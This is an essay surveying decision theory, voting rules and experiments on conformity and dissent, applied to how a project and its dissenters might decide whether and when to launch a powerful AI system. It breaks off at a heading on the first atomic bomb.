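OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that waiting gains nothing if further information can't resolve the uncertainty. A dissenter who asks for a year's delay should therefore be able to say what the project would learn in that time. Delay can also do permanent harm, and the chapter gives the example of postponing climate policy, which allows irreversible warming.

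Another condition is the source of the information. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) explains that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. But some information about AI models arrives only when people use them, as OpenAI found with its long-task model. If a project can learn only by running the system, the best choice may be a small, reversible activation.

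The answer also depends on the estimated chance of disaster. If that chance is 1 per cent instead of 5, activating now and waiting for the perfect study have the same value, 89. Leaders and dissenters who accept the same theory can therefore disagree about delay because they estimate the odds differently. The OECD describes a similar result from Costa Rica, where researchers found that option value justified conserving more forest but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forest's value right.

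### How long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people die every day. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years if a launch succeeds, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching immediately then gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent. If a successful launch added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

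A project can usually do better than either extreme by waiting while researchers make the system safer. As a rough rule, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the share of people who would die that year, which is about 2.5 per cent when people have 40 years left. If a year's work would cut the risk from 20 per cent to 17, the chance of success would rise from 80 per cent to 83, a relative increase of nearly 4 per cent, so the project should wait. If it would cut the risk only from 5 per cent to 4, the relative increase would be about 1 per cent, so the project should launch.

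Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow safety research both favour an early launch, because fast research soon removes most of the danger and slow research adds little safety during a delay. In most of his cases, the best delay is less than ten years. He also expects research to go fastest just after developers have built the system, when they can study it directly, so he often recommends building it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

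In another version, nobody knows the system's initial risk, which could be anything from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers test the system each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30 per cent risk fails a test 30 per cent of the time. The best plan makes the launch depend on the results, and no fixed date can match it. The tests would expose a very dangerous system but couldn't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to let the results change their decision. Dissenters therefore have a good reason to ask leadership to write down, before a test, which results would stop the launch.

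Bostrom's limit of 97 per cent is nearly a thousand times as high as the 1 in 1,000 that Saunders thought too risky. Much of the difference arises because Bostrom's paper considers only the interests of people alive today. In a reply to readers of the online version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he said he wouldn't argue that this view is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse after considering everything.

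Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, people might pause too early, decide it was pointless, and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work might also move to less scrupulous developers.

### A rival who will not wait

The project that could wait a year for a perfect study might have a rival that could activate its own system during that year. Whoever goes first takes the whole gain and ends the race, but everyone suffers if the system fails. If the rival's system also has a 5 per cent chance of failing, coming second is worth −50 to the project. If the probability that the rival goes first is *r*, waiting is worth 85 − 145*r*, which is better than activating now (worth 45) only if *r* is below about 28 per cent. For the study that catches 60 per cent of bad systems, the limit is 16 per cent.

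Those figures describe the project's own interests. Someone who doesn't care which company benefits would value the rival's activation at 45, the same as the project's. That person would want the project to wait for the perfect study unless the rival had more than an 80 per cent chance of going first. That threshold drops to about 19 per cent if the rival is careless and its system has a 20 per cent chance of causing disaster. Leaders who say they must hurry for the public's sake therefore need evidence that the rival is close to launching and that its system is more dangerous than theirs.

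*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models the extreme case, a two-player race in which the rival will launch if the project doesn't. The leader pays to build the system and takes most or all of the gain, but both players suffer the full loss from a disaster, whoever launches. The expected loss from disaster is therefore the same for leading and following, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. In the running example, going first is worth 95 more than coming second, whether the loss from a disaster is 1,000 or a million.

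Suppose that launching the system costs 10, that it has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, and that a disaster would cost each player 1,000. Tan's formulas then give three thresholds for the value of a working system:

- Above about 10.5, a player would rather launch than let the rival do so.
- Above about 63, launching brings the player a positive return on average.
- Above about 116, launching is worthwhile once both players' losses count.

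Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region", because each player would launch there even though it expects to lose by launching. A worse disaster raises the second threshold but leaves the first unchanged, so the region grows. A system worth 100 is outside the region but below the third threshold. Launching it would, on average, benefit the company but leave the two players worse off in total.

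A player who thinks its rival is less careful has a further reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If a company believes its system is 95 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 90 per cent, launching first seems to avoid an expected loss of 50. That exceeds the cost of launching, so the company would launch even a worthless system to stop the rival. A company therefore races faster when it fears disaster more. Both companies can believe they are the safer one, but at least one must be wrong. A dissenter who shows that the project is no safer than its rival removes this reason to hurry.

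Tan considers several ways to change the incentives. A regulator could make the leader post a deposit and forfeit it for launching without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice one player's loss from the disaster to make the leader as cautious as someone who counts both players' losses. Tan admits that this is impossible for a global catastrophe. A treaty could instead guarantee the loser a share of the gain, which would have to be about 45 per cent in the example. Reliable monitoring would let the leader slow down while its rival was far behind, but could start a sprint once the rival came close.

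The result depends heavily on the assumption that somebody is about to launch. Tan compares launching first with coming second and leaves out the case in which neither player launches, which is usually what a dissenter wants. In the Cold War, by contrast, a side that held back could expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war did discourage a first strike. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who modelled the choice before a race begins, found that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise finds that self-interested states may pause, and in one of its four possible "strategic worlds" both players find it rational to do so. These models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what the rival will do.

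### When any one party can act alone

A dangerous launch can also happen without greed or fear of a rival. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who can each take the same risky step. They all want what is best for everyone and will act only if they think the step does more good than harm. The step goes ahead if even one of them overestimates its value, so it tends to happen too often, a tendency called the unilateralist's curse.

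In the model, each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If *p* is the probability that one person mistakes a harmful step for a good one, and *N* people judge independently, the probability that somebody takes the step is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1. One person then takes the harmful step 16 per cent of the time. If three people can each act alone, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 40 per cent. The chance rises to about 50 per cent with four people and 97 per cent with twenty.

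The paper gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same and hadn't, but one optimist was enough to start a plague. In an AI company, usually only the leadership can approve a release, so the curse applies mainly between companies. It also applies within a company if several employees can each copy a model's weights and publish them.

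A veto creates the reverse problem. If any one of several people can block a step, the most pessimistic of them decides, and good projects fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

### Remedies and the principle of conformity

The obvious remedy is for the people involved to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, but this may not be enough. People can still disagree after a full discussion, and sometimes they can't have one, for instance if the dispute is about whether to reveal a dangerous discovery.

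People can also allow for the curse privately. Experienced bidders at auctions bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is likely to be whoever overestimated it most. Similarly, someone thinking of acting alone should ask what the step is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under their assumptions, two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. With four people, the higher threshold cuts the chance that someone takes a step worth −1 from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent, while a step worth +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time.

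Few people could do these calculations for a real decision, so the paper also suggests ways for members to defer to others. The group could let its tallest member decide, which removes the bias because that person is no more likely to be an optimist than a pessimist. More realistically, members could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or each act only if they think a majority would agree. Biologists took another approach in 1974, when they paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until a 1975 conference at Asilomar could agree on guidelines.

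These remedies rest on what the paper calls the "principle of conformity". People who act for the common good should become less likely to take or block a step alone, to the point where the group should no longer be biased either way. They don't have to change their minds, and the paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought." A lone engineer with a veto should therefore hesitate to use it for the same reason that a lone executive should hesitate to launch, but the engineer can still say why she thinks the others are wrong.

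The result of a vote depends partly on who can vote. People who thought the technology dangerous may never have learned to build it, so a vote among those who can launch it would be biased towards launching. The same bias arises in a company if the objectors have left, as Saunders reports happened at OpenAI. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the launch would affect, but leave the question open.

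### Whether history favours people who acted alone

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks society often has the curse under control. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such dangers. Armstrong says the curse matters most where no such protection exists, as with small risks of enormous harm, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three categories.

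A stronger objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have improved history. In an earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas acknowledged that the principle could have required Galileo to obey the Church. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, adds the examples of Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning in 1983 to be a false alarm. According to the essay, people already face so much pressure to conform that a principle adding to it would hold back progress.

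Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that the curse may have been useful in the past because it offset an excessive respect for authority, which is weaker among scientists today. The 2013 version adds luck as a possible explanation. Centuries of scientific risk-taking might amount to one large bet on innovation that happened to succeed, which wouldn't prove that the bet was wise.

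One reader of the essay noted that the model assumes everybody is trying to serve the common good, which was not true of all the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret before Daniel Ellsberg leaked them. Another argued that technology now lets individuals do far more lasting damage than in the past.

The historical examples support the freedom to speak and to refuse more strongly than the freedom to launch. Petrov declined to pass on a warning that might have led to nuclear war, and Tubman's rescues put no distant population at risk. None of these people switched on something that could have killed millions if they were wrong. The 2013 version also warns that the principle could help powerful groups act together, such as a criminal cartel that society would prefer broke up. A company's leaders could similarly misuse the principle by telling a dissenter to conform to a majority that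 the leaders had picked themselves.

### How many people should have to agree

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave an argument for majority voting, now known as the jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is wrong more than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

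Suppose five judges vote on a launch whose true value is either −1 or +1. Their errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, so each judge is right 84 per cent of the time. The results depend on how many yes votes the launch needs:

| Yes votes needed | Chance that a bad launch goes ahead | Chance that a good launch is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone may act) | 58% | 0.01% |
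| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 (majority) | 3% | 3% |
| 4 (supermajority) | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.01% | 58% |

Majority rule makes the fewest mistakes overall if good and bad launches are equally likely, but one kind of mistake may do more harm than the other. Unanimity does better than majority rule if a bad launch does more than about 18 times as much harm as missing a good one. A supermajority rule, which requires more than a bare majority (here four votes out of five), beats both when a bad launch does between about 5 and 149 times as much harm as missing a good one. Proposals for an outside board that decides by supermajority are meant as a compromise between majority rule and unanimity.

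These limits come from the strength of the evidence in each vote. A judge who is right 84 per cent of the time is about 5.3 times as likely to vote yes on a good launch as on a bad one. If the vote is four to one in favour, the dissent cancels one yes vote, and the remaining three give odds of about 149 to 1 that the launch is good. Five votes in favour give odds of about 4,200 to 1. If a bad launch would be more than 4,200 times as harmful as missing a good one, even a unanimous vote isn't enough to justify launching.

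A dissenter with better information should count for more. If her errors are half as large as the others', perhaps because she ran the tests herself, she is right 98 per cent of the time, and her vote against the other four reduces the odds from 149 to 1 to about 18 to 1.

The case for unanimity also depends on how likely the launch was to be good before anyone voted. In the first example, the system had a 95 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000. With five judges voting, majority rule would be worth about 90 on average, a four-out-of-five rule about 78, and unanimity only 40. Unanimity would be slightly worse than launching without asking anyone, which was worth 45, because it would block so many good systems. If the loss from a disaster were 100,000 instead, majority rule would lose 63 on average, while the four-out-of-five rule would gain 64 and unanimity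 about 40.

### Shared errors and second attempts

The calculations so far assume that the judges make independent mistakes. Colleagues who read the same test report and work for the same company will often make the same mistake. If the five judges share all their errors, they are no better than one judge, and every voting rule lets a bad launch through 16 per cent of the time.

Suppose half of the variance in each judge's error comes from something all five share, such as a faulty test. A unanimous panel then approves a bad launch 1.5 per cent of the time, about 150 times as often as before. Five votes in favour give odds of only about 39 to 1 that the launch is good, and four votes against one give about 6 to 1. A leader who says "only one person out of five objected" may therefore have much weaker evidence than it seems. Adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't help much, since even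 a majority vote among a thousand would be wrong about 8 per cent of the time.

Shared errors weaken the protection that unanimity offers, but they don't necessarily make majority rule the better choice. In the same example, they raise the chance that a majority approves a bad launch from 3 per cent to 11 per cent. Unanimity is then better than majority rule if a bad launch is more than about 3.4 times as bad as a missed good one. The better remedy is to find judges who would make different mistakes, such as outside testers who use their own methods.

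The case for unanimity is stronger if the project can try again after a blocked launch. The only harm from a block is then the delay, unless a rival takes the lead or people die in the meantime. If losing a good system for ever counts as a loss of 100, delaying it as 10 and a disaster as 1,000, then a disaster is 100 times as bad as a mistaken block when the project can try again, and ten times as bad when it can't. The higher ratio is enough to favour unanimity over majority rule when good and bad systems are equally likely.

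If five separate panels considered the launch in turn and each needed a unanimous vote to approve it, the chance that at least one would approve would be 94 per cent for a good system and 0.05 per cent for a bad one. Under majority rule, the chance of approving a bad system would rise to 15 per cent. These figures hold only if each panel has new members or new evidence. If the same five people were asked about the same test results until they agreed, their approval would mostly depend on how long they were willing to keep objecting.

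### The cost of agreement and strategic voting

Even when a retry is possible, unanimity can be hard to reach. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), asked which voting rule a person would choose before knowing which side they would be on in later disputes. As a rule requires more people to agree, the person is less likely to suffer from a decision that others impose. But the group also needs more time and effort to agree, and the last few people to agree can demand favours in return for their votes. The best rule minimises the combined burden of imposed decisions and of reaching agreement.

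Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority. They thought people would want rules closer to unanimity for decisions that could severely harm them, and less demanding rules for routine matters. A project that followed this reasoning might let a manager approve an ordinary software update but require nearly everyone on a panel to approve an irreversible activation. Such a rule protects only people who have a vote, however, so a panel of a company's employees could unanimously agree to put everyone else at risk.

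Requiring unanimity can also change how people vote. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that it can make a jury more likely to convict an innocent person. Under unanimity, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who privately doubts the defendant's guilt may reason that, in that case, eleven other people have seen convincing evidence, and so vote to convict despite those doubts. If every juror reasons like this, a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence of guilt than it appears.

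The same thing could happen to the five judges. Suppose each has seen a test result that is right 84 per cent of the time, good and bad systems are equally likely, and the judges think launching a bad system is as bad as failing to launch a good one. If they all vote strategically, a judge with an unfavourable result will still vote yes about 54 per cent of the time. The panel will approve a bad system 8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.01 per cent if everyone votes honestly and 3 per cent under majority rule.

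The danger is much smaller if the judges fear a disaster more. When they think a bad launch is ten times as bad as missing a good one, a judge with an unfavourable result votes yes only about 20 per cent of the time, and the panel approves a bad launch 0.35 per cent of the time. Unanimity therefore backfires most when judges are keen to launch, though a project may want a strict rule because its members are keen.

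Feddersen and Pesendorfer assumed that jurors don't talk to each other before they vote. Peter Coughlan argued in 2000 that unanimity can work well if jurors who want similar things first share what they know, or if a split vote leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal. For a launch panel, the remedy would be for each judge to disclose their test results before anyone votes, so that nobody has to guess what the others' votes mean.

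## Experiments on dissent and group decisions

Researchers have tested many of these predictions on volunteers, usually in tasks where the experimenter knows the right answer and can count how often a group finds it. Nobody can score the decision to switch on a new AI system this way. The volunteers are also mostly strangers with little at stake, so the experiments are better evidence of why groups make mistakes than of how often an AI company would make them.

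### Voting rules

In 2000 Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested whether people vote against their own evidence when a verdict must be unanimous. Students in groups of three or six each drew a ball from a hidden jar before voting on which of two jars it was. Each ball indicated the correct jar 70 per cent of the time. The researchers treated one answer as a conviction, which required a majority in some trials and a unanimous vote in others. Everyone earned more if the group was right.

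The theory of strategic voting predicts that, under unanimity, a voter whose ball suggests innocence will still vote to convict 31 per cent of the time in a group of three and 65 per cent in a group of six. The students did so about 36 and 48 per cent of the time, so they voted strategically, but less than predicted in the larger groups. As a result, groups wrongly convicted less often under unanimity than under majority rule.

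For a launch panel, a wrongful conviction corresponds to approving a bad system. If six judges behaved like the students, and everyone with favourable evidence voted yes, they would approve a bad system about 7 per cent of the time, compared with the 19 per cent the theory predicts. They would also block a good system 64 per cent of the time.

Some groups held a straw poll before the vote, and most students reported their draws honestly. In 2011, Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv let groups discuss the evidence freely and found that different voting rules then led to much the same decisions. A launch panel may therefore gain more from sharing its evidence than from adjusting the number of votes required. But everyone in the jar experiment wanted the group to be right and knew how reliable a ball was as evidence. A panel member who holds shares in the company has a reason to withhold an unfavorable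 result, and nobody knows exactly how reliable a safety test is.

A panel can also let members disagree without blocking. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe compared unanimity with a majority rule that gives each member a separate veto. The separate veto lets a member with mild doubts vote no and keep the veto for serious objections. This rule worked better than unanimity, as the researchers had predicted, but the results also suggested that the wording of the veto can change how people vote.

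Majority rule can lead a group to settle when it would do better to wait. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023) had groups bargain over a sum of money that might grow if they delayed. Under majority rule, a member may settle early for fear that the others will leave them out of a later deal. Requiring unanimity removes that fear, and it led to less premature agreement in the experiment. A project whose teams compete for credit or money might rush for a similar reason, but the participants risked only a smaller payment and put no one else in danger.

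### One person acting for everyone

The unilateralist's curse also appears in experiments. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight studies with 1,518 people. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges said what they would do in imagined situations. In others, members of the public played games for money. Everyone who could act had the same goal but different information.

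A simulation on Modeling Commons, a site for sharing models, uses a simple version of the problem. Only one of two boxes contains a reward, and a group opens box A unless at least one member chooses box B. Suppose five people each have a private clue that is right 70 per cent of the time, and everyone whose clue favours B chooses it. When the reward is in A, the group will open B 83 per cent of the time. Yet if one clue favours B and four favour A, the chance that the reward is in B is only about 7 per cent.

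Participants in Lewis and colleagues' studies often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made some of them hold back. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often. Fear of responsibility reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

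Only a few companies can build a frontier model, so this fear might restrain their leaders too. But it might not restrain a chief executive who believes a rival will launch anyway, or who can later point to a committee's approval. The AI researchers in the study answered questions about imagined cases, with no competitor or investors waiting.

### When each member holds part of the evidence

In a large project, one team may know about a security fault and another about a strange test result, while neither knows enough to object. Psychologists call such a problem a "hidden profile" if the best choice becomes clear only after people combine what they know.

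Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. Every student received all the good points of each weaker candidate but only two of the bad ones, and all three bad points of the best candidate but only three of the good ones. Most students therefore began by favouring a weaker candidate.

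The researchers formed groups according to what the students favoured before they talked, and analysed 135 groups:

| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same weaker candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, but nobody favoured the best | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one favoured the best | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 100% |

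Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed. They mentioned 71 per cent of the available information, compared with 54 per cent. One group that agreed from the start exchanged no information about the candidates. It made little difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three favoured different candidates.

A dissenter who was right clearly helped, but the evidence that a mistaken dissenter helps is much weaker. If one more of the 28 groups that agreed had found the best pilot, the difference between 7 and 26 per cent would no longer have been statistically significant. The researchers also couldn't assign people to groups entirely at random, because they needed students who already held particular views.

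Earlier results were also mixed. In the 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus that began this line of research, groups given information meant to divide them did no better than groups meant to agree (12 per cent chose correctly, against 24 per cent). In a 2002 study by Brodbeck and others, a lone dissenter also made little difference, but half the groups in which all three members disagreed found the right answer, which one member of each group had favoured from the start.

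A review before a launch can at least be more than an exchange of preferences. Members could write down what they know and what they would choose before they hear from anyone else. Somebody then has to combine what they wrote. *Group-level integrative complexity*, by Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues, describes an experiment with four conditions and 12 groups of four students in each. The researchers found that dissent led groups to consider more perspectives, while pausing to recapitulate the discussion step by step helped them combine those perspectives.

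The students choosing a pilot had advantages that a launch panel lacks. The experimenters told them that one candidate was clearly best and that each student had information the others didn't. No student had authority over another. The students also had no reason to want a particular candidate, whereas a company's staff usually know which answer leadership wants.

### Real dissent and assigned dissent

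If nobody objects, a chair might ask someone to argue against the launch. The Catholic Church made a similar role official in 1587, appointing a "devil's advocate" to look for reasons not to declare someone a saint. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that an assigned critic can replace a real one, and describes two experiments on the question in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

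In her first experiment, participants sat at computers and discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive. The other members' messages were scripted. Some participants saw everyone agree on a low sum, while others saw one member argue for a high one, either as her own opinion or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases. People facing the real dissenter thought about both sides, whereas those facing a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending what they already believed.

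In the second experiment, published in 2001, Nemeth and her colleagues used a management problem to compare a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. One advocate kept her own view hidden, one was known to disagree with what she was arguing, and one was known to believe it. Only the real dissenter improved the number or quality of the solutions that participants later proposed, even though the third advocate believed the same thing and used the same words. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a part because they can't persuade a role-player to change position.

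Neither experiment measured whether a group made the right decision. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that a longer list of creative solutions may not include a better one. They also cite reviews which found that devil's advocates and similar techniques improve group decisions, although the added structure may be the cause. An assigned critic is therefore probably better than nobody, but leadership shouldn't treat one as a substitute for the engineer who actually objects. A project that moves her off the panel and asks a supporter to present her case could lose much of the benefit of her dissent.

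AI systems can now act as the critic too. In 2023 Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues had people use an AI model's advice to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and found that groups relied on it more than individuals did, whether or not it was right. In a 2024 experiment they added a devil's advocate powered by a language model. When it argued against the AI's recommendation, they found some evidence that groups became better at judging when to follow the advice. Both experiments used much weaker models than today's, and the groups weren't judging the AI itself. If a panel takes advice from the model it may release, or from a close relative of that model, the adviser may have the same fault the panel is looking for.

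### What one ally does

A person who disagrees may keep quiet when everyone else agrees. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, asked college students to say aloud which of three lines matched another in length. People working alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. In the experiment, each participant was in a group whose other members all worked for Asch and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 trials. The 123 participants went along with them in 36.8 per cent of those trials, though about a quarter never did.

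A majority of three had nearly as much effect as a majority of fifteen. A single partner who gave the right answer reduced errors to a quarter of their usual level. Errors also fell, to 9 per cent, when one of Asch's helpers gave an answer even more wrong than the majority's. Breaking the majority's unanimity seems to have made it easier for people to report what they saw.

Asch also tested the effect of losing a partner. When the partner joined the majority after six trials, participants conformed about as often as if they had never had support. When he left the room for an appointment instead, their errors rose less. A colleague who resigns from an AI company might likewise leave the remaining staff somewhat more willing to dissent, though a few minutes of judging lines is weak evidence about what happens over months in an office.

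The basic result has replicated well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33 per cent, which fell to 25 per cent when they paid for correct answers. People conformed 38 per cent of the time on political questions, which had no correct answer. An earlier analysis they cite found an average error rate of 25 per cent across 44 close replications.

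Higher stakes can make people more likely to conform. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Robert Baron and others in which 90 participants had to identify people they had seen. Paying for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. Conforming on a hard task may be sensible, because other people's answers are useful evidence to someone who is unsure. Deciding whether to switch on the system is both important and hard, so a dissenter may be especially likely to defer. If her colleagues are deferring too, their agreement is very weak evidence that they are right.

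Asch's participants faced strangers they never had to meet again, and colleagues may exert more pressure. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (2024) lists a replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which people conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. A project could weaken this pressure by collecting each person's vote in writing before the go/no-go review, the meeting where named people each say whether to proceed. A public roll call in which junior staff answer last would be closer to Asch's design.

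### Speaking up to a superior

Authority adds to the pressure. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In one version, 26 of 40 people continued to the maximum shock, but only 4 of 40 did so after seeing two apparent fellow participants refuse. Seeing someone refuse may not always be enough to make people stop, however. In Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, which stopped at a much lower voltage for ethical reasons, 63 per cent of those who saw one person refuse were willing to go on, compared with 70 per cent of those who saw no refusal.

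Experienced professionals can also hesitate to overrule a superior, so giving someone the authority to stop something doesn't ensure that they will use it. In 1971 C. R. Harper and colleagues had airline captains pretend to become incapacitated during simulated landings. In about a quarter of the flights, the simulated aircraft hit the ground because the first officer didn't take over in time. The first officers had the authority to take control, and in a real flight their own lives would have been at risk.

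People resist orders better when they understand the danger and can consult others. In a hospital study that Charles Hofling and colleagues published in 1966, a doctor the nurses had never met phoned and ordered twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Of 22 nurses, 21 were ready to give it before an observer stopped them. Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar test in 1977 with a familiar drug and a doctor whose name the nurses knew, and they let the nurses talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 prepared to follow the order. Staff at an AI company are often closer to the nurses in the first study, because they work with a new kind of system and secrecy may prevent them from consulting colleagues on other teams.

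Hospitals have tried training people to challenge their seniors, with mixed results. In a 2009 study by May Pian-Smith and colleagues, 40 trainee anaesthetists practised challenging a senior doctor in a simulated operation. They challenged more often and more effectively after a session that taught them to raise a concern at least twice. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice alone may explain some of the improvement. In a 2016 randomised trial of 71 qualified anaesthetists by Daniel Raemer and colleagues, those who had attended a workshop on speaking up were no more likely to speak up than those who hadn't yet attended it.

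The senior person's behaviour may matter more. In a 2014 trial by Maria Barzallo Salazar and colleagues, a surgeon either encouraged medical students to speak up during a simulated operation or discouraged them, and later made a deliberate mistake. Of the encouraged students, 82 per cent spoke up, compared with 30 per cent of the others. A leader can easily encourage dissent by asking for objections before stating a view. However, the students could see the mistake and had little to lose, whereas an AI researcher may have only a suspicion and may risk losing a job by raising it.

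Fear of reprisal is difficult to study in a laboratory, but Laura Boudreau and colleagues studied it at a garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. They telephoned workers to ask whether their managers harassed them. For some workers, the system recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so a recorded complaint didn't prove that the worker had complained. The researchers could later subtract the expected number of false complaints. With this protection, the estimated rate of physical harassment was nearly four times as high as with ordinary questions, and the rate of threatening behaviour was 45 per cent higher.

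An AI company could use the same method to find out how many employees think a launch is unsafe, or feel unable to say so. It suits a yes-or-no question put to many people. It can't protect the one engineer who knows about a fault, because describing it will often identify her.

### How people read a lucky escape

Leaders may answer an objection by pointing out that earlier systems caused no disaster. This is a fair argument if those systems worked as intended, but a weak one if the project was lucky.

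Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of an imaginary space mission. The mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by chance (a near miss). Ratings after a near miss were much like those after a success, and both differed significantly from ratings after a failure. In further studies, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't.

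A near miss should often raise the estimated risk of disaster. Suppose a project thinks its system is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 10 per cent chance of disaster per use, or fairly safe, with a 1 per cent chance. The average risk is 5.5 per cent. Suppose also that near misses happen in 30 per cent of uses of the dangerous system and 3 per cent of uses of the safer one. One use without any trouble should lower the estimated risk to about 4.5 per cent, while one near miss should raise it to about 9 per cent.

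Dillon and Tinsley found signs that people felt safer after a near miss even though they hadn't lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Asking leaders to estimate that probability might therefore fail to reveal that they have become more willing to take the risk.

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rate the same decision more highly if it happens to end well. Their first experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 and found the same bias. A dissenter may therefore lose credibility if the harm they warned of doesn't happen, even if the warning was reasonable.

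Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin which found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but take more precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

Records from real organisations suggest the same. In data from 1990 to 2007, airlines seem to have learned from near misses in recognised categories that had already caused accidents. They may have missed the lessons of other near misses, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015). AI developers have had few accidents from which to build such categories, which may help explain why OpenAI took until July 2026 to understand the unauthorised traffic its engineers had seen in May.

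Research on NASA suggests that leaders can help people recognise near misses. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, a BYU News article, describes a study of problems on uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. People recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised a project's significance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. The study covered real missions, but the leaders' messages were not randomly assigned, so other changes at NASA may explain part of the difference. NASA lost the crews of Challenger and Columbia after earlier flights had survived similar faults.

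## Physics projects: the first atomic bomb and particle colliders

Nobody had set off a nuclear explosion before July 1945, so the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had no earlier successes or near misses to judge by. When one of them asked whether the bomb could burn up the atmosphere, they had to rely on a calculation. They worked for the Manhattan Project, the secret American bomb programme that began in 1942. General Leslie Groves ran the project, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

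### Whether the air could burn

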